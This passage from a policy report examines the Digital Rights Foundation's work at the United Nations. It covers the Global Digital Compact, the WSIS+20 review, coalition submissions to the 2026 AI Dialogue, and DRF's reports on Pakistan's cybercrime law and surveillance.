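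The wording on internet shutdowns, by contrast, became stronger. The first draft called on states to refrain from shutdowns but added that any restrictions should be lawful, necessary and proportionate, which a government could read as permission for some. States dropped that qualification and promised to "refrain from Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access". This goes further than the feminist principles, which opposed only disruptions that break human rights standards. Pakistan accepted the promise in September 2024 and cut mobile internet across Balochistan in August 2025.

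### The criticism that the Compact leaves corporate power intact

Some groups thought the whole approach was too lenient towards technology companies. One was the Global Digital Justice Forum, whose members include IT for Change, Third World Network and the feminist network DAWN, all with roots in the Global South, as well as trade unions and some Northern organisations. Its *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* opposed a model of digital governance that the forum said entrenches corporate power. The South Centre (2024) viewed the first draft more favourably, calling the AI panel timely and the demands for platform transparency necessary, but found that important pieces were missing.

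This criticism starts from the fact that a few companies own the largest platforms and much of the data and computing power AI depends on. Transparency reports and human rights assessments may improve how these companies behave, but they don't change this ownership, so a country with no realistic alternative still has to accept the companies' terms. If so, a compact that deals only with behaviour will leave the Global South nearly as dependent as before.

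States conceded part of this. Global Partners Digital had regretted that the first draft did not mention market dominance. By June, the co-facilitators had added a principle, kept in the adopted text, that a fair share in the digital economy depends on "tackling existing concentrations" of technology and market power. But the critics are right that the commitments on the digital economy contain little that would do so. States promise to help small firms compete and to support fair competition in general terms, but not to use competition law against dominant companies or to tax them more. They also promote the transfer of technology only "on mutually agreed terms", so a company that prefers to keep its technology can refuse.

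The Compact is weak on corporate power because the General Assembly cannot break up a company and adopted the text by consensus. The United States, home to most of the largest platforms, was unlikely to accept a serious attack on them. The weakness may still do harm.

Internet engineers and other technical experts feared instead that governments would do too much. Their open letter, reported in July 2024, warned that the draft could "mandate more centralized governance" of the internet. The Global Digital Justice Forum, which wanted governments to do more about digital power, defended the need for a Compact in its reply, *Why the people of the world need a Global Digital Compact*. Many civil society groups took a middle position. Their joint statement, ARTICLE 19's *UN*, welcomed the Compact's adoption and its human rights language but asked for more concrete commitments.

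This dispute is awkward for DRF because it depends on multistakeholder processes to take part in governance, and those processes also include Meta and Google. The March 2023 consultation that DRF attended led to direct criticism of the platforms' business model, but the principles DRF later helped write concentrated on rights, safety and participation. That was a reasonable choice for an NGO with a helpline. A faster way to report deepfakes would help its callers even if Meta remained just as powerful, though Meta would still decide whether to provide it.

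## Submissions to the United Nations since the Compact

Since states adopted the Compact in September 2024, DRF has addressed the UN mostly through the Global Digital Rights Coalition (GDRC), a group of NGOs formed for the WSIS+20 review. The coalition's texts are about how UN bodies should work and what they should ask of states and companies. DRF has also written to the UN human rights office in its own name, mainly about Pakistan and its neighbours.

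### How the Global Digital Rights Coalition works

The archived page of the Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS lists 25 members during the review, including international NGOs such as Access Now and ARTICLE 19 and regional ones such as the Media Foundation for West Africa. In early 2026 the members extended their work to other UN processes, including the AI Dialogue and a working group on data governance. The group, now called the Global Digital Rights Coalition, lists 23 members on its current page. New groups need a nomination from an existing member, which they may request.

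DRF's name on a GDRC text shows that DRF accepted the text and was willing to support it before governments, but not that DRF wrote any of it. The coalition called one submission "jointly authored" by 25 organisations, but in a group that large, a few people usually write and the rest comment. DRF may have drafted passages on gender-based violence, which it knows well, but several other members could also have written them. Global Partners Digital hosts the coalition's web pages, so it probably does at least some of the coordination.

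### Three requests in the WSIS+20 review

The diplomats in charge of the WSIS+20 review began with an outline called the Elements Paper. In July 2025, 18 members of the Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS, including DRF, responded with the *Joint Input to Elements Paper for the WSIS+20 overall review*. They proposed new wording paragraph by paragraph and listed earlier UN texts that supported most of their proposals. This was sensible because diplomats can more easily defend language their governments have already accepted. It also makes the coalition's influence harder to trace, since anyone else could have taken the same language from the same texts.

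The coalition wanted a permanent IGF with adequate, dedicated funding. In December 2025, states made the IGF permanent but left funding to be decided later. They also met a less prominent request, that the IGF help follow up the Compact. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, the 2027 review of the Compact will draw on contributions from the IGF. The coalition can claim only a small share of the credit, because support for a stronger IGF was already widespread. The coalition itself cited one example of that support, the statement from NETmundial+10, a 2024 conference on internet governance in Brazil.

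The coalition's second request was for the UN human rights office to become a co-facilitator of the WSIS action line on ethics. Action lines are the themes into which WSIS divides its work, and UN agencies facilitate each one. The role would have given the office a formal part in carrying out and reviewing the WSIS commitments. States did not agree. In the resolution, they "note" the office's advice on technology and recall that it contributes to the action lines, but give it no new role or money.

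The coalition had asked for attention to gender across all the action lines. States told the facilitators to treat gender equality as a core theme and to involve UN Women fully.

The third request was to carry out the Compact through existing WSIS bodies instead of building a parallel system. The coalition proposed that the UN Group on the Information Society, which coordinates the digital work of UN agencies, write a joint road map for the Compact and WSIS by 2026. States adopted this almost as proposed, and both texts contain the phrase "approach to digital cooperation that avoids duplication".

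Despite the close match, Switzerland is a more likely source of the wording than the coalition, because it had a seat in the negotiations and the coalition itself described the road map as a Swiss idea. The coalition's support may still have helped. States left out what would have mattered most to NGOs. The resolution includes neither the guarantee of "meaningful multistakeholder participation" in the coalition's version of the road map nor the advisory body of stakeholders that Switzerland had proposed and the coalition had backed.

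Some of the coalition's other requests relate more directly to DRF's work at home, including those on surveillance. In the Compact, states promised only to comply with international law on surveillance. The WSIS+20 resolution goes further, calling on them to use surveillance technology only in line with international human rights law, including the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality, and to provide legal redress. The *Joint Statement on WSIS & Human Rights*, by the Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS and the Global Digital Justice Forum, had asked for the same principles in response to the first draft of the outcome. It also asked states to review their existing surveillance laws, which the resolution doesn't require.

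States did not always accept proposals based on earlier UN language. The coalition cited a 2024 General Assembly resolution to support a commitment by states to stop using technologies that cannot comply with human rights law, but states left the commitment out of the new resolution. The new resolution also does not mention the UN convention on discrimination against women, which the coalition had wanted among the treaties at the start of the text.

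### The AI Dialogue of July 2026

In May 2026 the coalition published a joint submission to the AI Dialogue, the yearly UN meeting that states had created under the Compact. DRF was again among the 25 authors. The Global Digital Rights Coalition's *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue* (2026) summarises three conditions for success: a focused agenda grounded in international law, a process open to all stakeholders, and coordination with existing UN work. In the submission itself, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) also asked for a standing agenda item on human rights.

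The first Dialogue had a session on human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight, one of four thematic clusters that Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes. However, this topic appears to come from the terms of reference that states adopted in August 2025, nine months before the coalition wrote. The coalition was defending an existing place for human rights and trying to make it permanent.

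After the meeting, the GDRC and four other coalitions assessed it in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They welcomed the Dialogue but found that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part in it, human rights came up unevenly, and governments had few chances to talk directly with other participants. DRF's name does not appear in the report, so its only visible link to the text is its membership of the GDRC.

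The passage closest to DRF's work is about sexual deepfakes. The coalitions call them "safety failures in their own right" and want developers to assess an AI system's effects on women before releasing it. If companies accept that description, they have reason to test whether a model will make sexual images of real people, and to withhold it if it does, rather than only closing the accounts of customers who misuse it. Testing before release would do less about models that people already run on their own computers.

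The coalitions also asked the co-chairs to name uses of AI that states should ban or suspend. Their list includes:

- biometric mass surveillance;
- social scoring that leads to harmful treatment;
- manipulative or deceptive design;
- systems that enable lethal force, or that choose targets without meaningful human control;
- systems that substantially increase the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

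The coalitions presented these as cases of "clear or emerging consensus". That seems too optimistic, at least for lethal force, because a ban on every system that enables it would cover much of what armies want from AI. A ban on biometric mass surveillance would matter a great deal in Pakistan, but governments that have paid for surveillance cameras have an obvious reason to resist it.

A more modest request was for help with visas, especially for participants from the Global South. The UN could grant this without any agreement on AI. The second Dialogue is due to take place in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Many participants will need American visas, so this help will matter more next year.

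The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of emerging agreement, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office, sets out:

1. AI has great promise for development, but countries must weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it well.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries benefit.
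3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The third and fourth points match the coalition's main themes, but they are so broad that almost any government or NGO could have asked for them. They record the co-chairs' observations, not commitments by states. The third point singles out children, whereas the five coalitions had put much of their emphasis on women. These points are only the headlines of a longer summary, so they don't show how the co-chairs dealt with deepfakes, bans or visas.

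### DRF's account of the Dialogue

According to Digital Rights Foundation's newsletter *July 2026* (2026), Nighat Dad said at the Dialogue that the Global South must stop serving as a testing ground for AI and demand accountability from the companies that shape its digital future. She also said that those who set the rules for AI are far removed from those it harms. DRF does not say which session she spoke in or whether she was on the official programme.

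DRF writes in the newsletter that the Dialogue brought together all 193 UN member states, but the United Nations counted delegations from 163 countries. All member states were invited, which may explain the mistake.

DRF also credits Dad with recommending the Dialogue. She did so jointly with the other members of the UN's advisory body on AI, and the Compact's first draft included the idea before they published their final report.

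### Human rights or economic power

The Global Digital Justice Forum, which had criticised the Compact for leaving corporate power intact, had different aims for the AI Dialogue. Its own May submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), asked states to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a basic norm. This principle comes from environmental law, where it means that all countries share a duty to act but rich countries, which did more to cause the damage, must do more to repair it. The forum applied it to AI because it believes the digital economy has extracted value from the South and left it with most of the long-term costs. The forum also wanted protection for local, traditional and Indigenous knowledge.

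The GDRC bases its argument on the rights of individuals. It argues that states must not spy on people unlawfully, companies must check their products for harm, and victims must have a remedy. A Pakistani journalist could use these standards against her own government as well as against Meta. The standards would not give Pakistan more computing power or a larger share of the profits from AI.

The forum's principle could give Pakistan's government a stronger claim to money and technology from rich countries, but duties between states don't by themselves protect the journalist from that government. The forum is right, though, that individual rights are hard to enforce against a company that a country cannot do without. Malaysia, for example, had trouble getting Meta and Google to apply for licences. People will probably prefer the GDRC's approach if they think the main danger is an abusive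 state, and the forum's if they worry more about dependence on foreign companies.

The disagreement is within the Global South as well as between South and North. IT for Change, an Indian NGO, runs the forum's secretariat, and most of the forum's members come from the South. The GDRC also has many Southern members, including DRF, Paradigm Initiative and a research centre at a law university in Delhi. The Global South therefore has no single position that DRF could represent at the UN.

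The two coalitions share members and work together. Six organisations, including APC, Derechos Digitales and Research ICT Africa, appear in both member lists attached to the joint WSIS+20 statement, while DRF appears only in the GDRC's. In it, the coalitions called for human rights safeguards and more diverse markets and infrastructure. The day after the AI Dialogue, they jointly held a session with the UN human rights office on limits to the use of AI, as part of a conference covered in Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

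States have listened sympathetically to the forum's economic demands but done little to meet them. The WSIS+20 resolution repeats the Compact's general language on market power and its limit on technology transfer, but adds no specific measures against dominant companies.

### DRF's own submissions to the UN human rights office

DRF's main individual submission since the Compact is about human rights defenders, meaning activists, lawyers, journalists and others who work to protect rights. In April 2025, the UN Human Rights Council told the UN human rights office to consult on the risks new technology poses to defenders and report on the results, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI submission to OHCHRs consultation on Protecting Human Rights Defenders*. DRF submitted its response in 2026.

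Digital Rights Foundation's *DRF Submission to OHCHR* describes how Pakistan uses cybercrime law against critics. The authorities registered 689 cases under PECA between January and August 2025, many of them against journalists for what they said online. In January 2026, a court in Islamabad sentenced the human rights lawyers Imaan Mazari and Hadi Ali Chattha to a total of 17 years each over social media posts. The longest term, ten years, was for cyberterrorism.

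DRF also compares Pakistan with its neighbours. Bangladesh, for example, replaced its Digital Security Act in 2023, but 58 of the 59 provisions in the new law came from the old one, some with small changes. DRF argues that laws spread from country to country, with both good and bad results. Pakistan's drafts of a data protection law borrow from the European Union's, while PECA reflects a global trend towards treating online speech as a security problem.

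The requests to companies are the most specific part of the submission. DRF wants them to measure success by whether harm falls and victims get help sooner, not by how many posts they remove. It asks them to:

- prepare for elections, protests and other tense periods in Pakistan, with risk assessments in local languages;
- give trusted NGOs and newsrooms a reporting channel with target response times and outside audits;
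- publish details of the Pakistani government's requests to remove posts or hand over user data;
- improve protection against hacking and mass harassment, and make it easier to recover a stolen account;
- check how customers will use surveillance and filtering products before selling them.

DRF backs the second request with research by Internews, which supports independent media. Internews found that NGOs in Meta's "Trusted Partner" programme sometimes waited weeks or months for a reply, even when someone was in imminent danger. A deadline and an audit would at least show whether Meta was improving. DRF also cites three decisions by the Oversight Board, on which Dad sits. They show Meta's successes as well as its mistakes. In one case, Meta took down an accusation of blasphemy that could have got someone killed. In another, it wrongly removed a journalist's comment about an election.

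How a company should respond is less clear when the government itself orders it to censor. DRF reports that TikTok complied with a high proportion of Pakistan's removal requests in late 2023. Its compliance may have removed some dangerous content, but it also risked silencing critics. X rejected many requests, and the interior ministry cited X's failure to comply to justify blocking the whole platform. Publishing the requests, as DRF suggests, would let people see what the government was trying to suppress, but companies would still have to decide when protecting one critic is worth the risk of everyone losing access.

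A second paper, Digital Rights Foundation's *Submission to United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights on new technologies* (2019), is about freedom of assembly. It appeared on DRF's website on 8 July 2026 as a file called *UNHCHR Report on new tech and FoA_ Submission 1*, but DRF dated it 15 October 2019, almost five years before the Compact. It therefore doesn't belong among the 2026 submissions, though it is still useful for comparison.

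In 2019, DRF asked the Human Rights Council to centre its analysis on activists and protesters from the Global South. Its main example was the "Safe City" camera network. Lahore had 8,000 cameras using technology from the Chinese company Huawei, and officials in Islamabad planned to get all the capital's cameras working before a large opposition march. DRF repeated its point that a leaked picture can put a woman in danger from her relatives, and concluded that women need privacy in order to protest.

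Earlier that year, pictures from Islamabad's cameras showing couples in their cars had leaked onto social media. In its 2026 submission, DRF discussed the camera network again and warned that facial recognition, combined with the national identity database, could let the state track human rights defenders.

### Other networks

DACSA, the regional coalition that DRF founded with groups in Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, is much smaller than the GDRC. DRF probably has more say over a DACSA statement than over a GDRC text with 25 authors, but the DACSA statement may carry less weight at the UN.

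DRF also belongs to the Global Network Initiative, whose members include large technology companies, NGOs, academics and investors. DRF reported its admission in its 2023 annual report. Membership gives it a regular way to meet companies it criticises. In July 2026, DRF's legal team attended a closed discussion on the UN Cybercrime Convention that the initiative organised with Global Partners Digital. It covered the convention's rules of procedure and a possible additional protocol. DRF's experience with PECA gives it a reason to follow both.

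DRF's tie to APC is looser. The two organisations worked together on the feminist principles for the Compact and both belong to the GDRC, but that doesn't make DRF a member of APC's network.

In March 2020, DRF and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, launched a website where people in Pakistan can anonymously report sexual images of children in English, Urdu or Pashto. The charity's analysts in Britain assess the reports, according to DRF's *All Posts in Newsletter*. In July 2026, DRF's legal lead, Aqsa Javed, and experts from India and Bangladesh compared remedies for online abuse at a webinar run by the Bangladesh Legal Aid and Services Trust.

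That month, DRF staff and interns also took a UN Development Programme course on writing to the committees that monitor human rights treaties. NGOs can send these committees their own evidence to consider alongside a government's official report. The treaties bind the states that have ratified them, including Pakistan, whereas the Compact and the WSIS+20 resolution are not binding.
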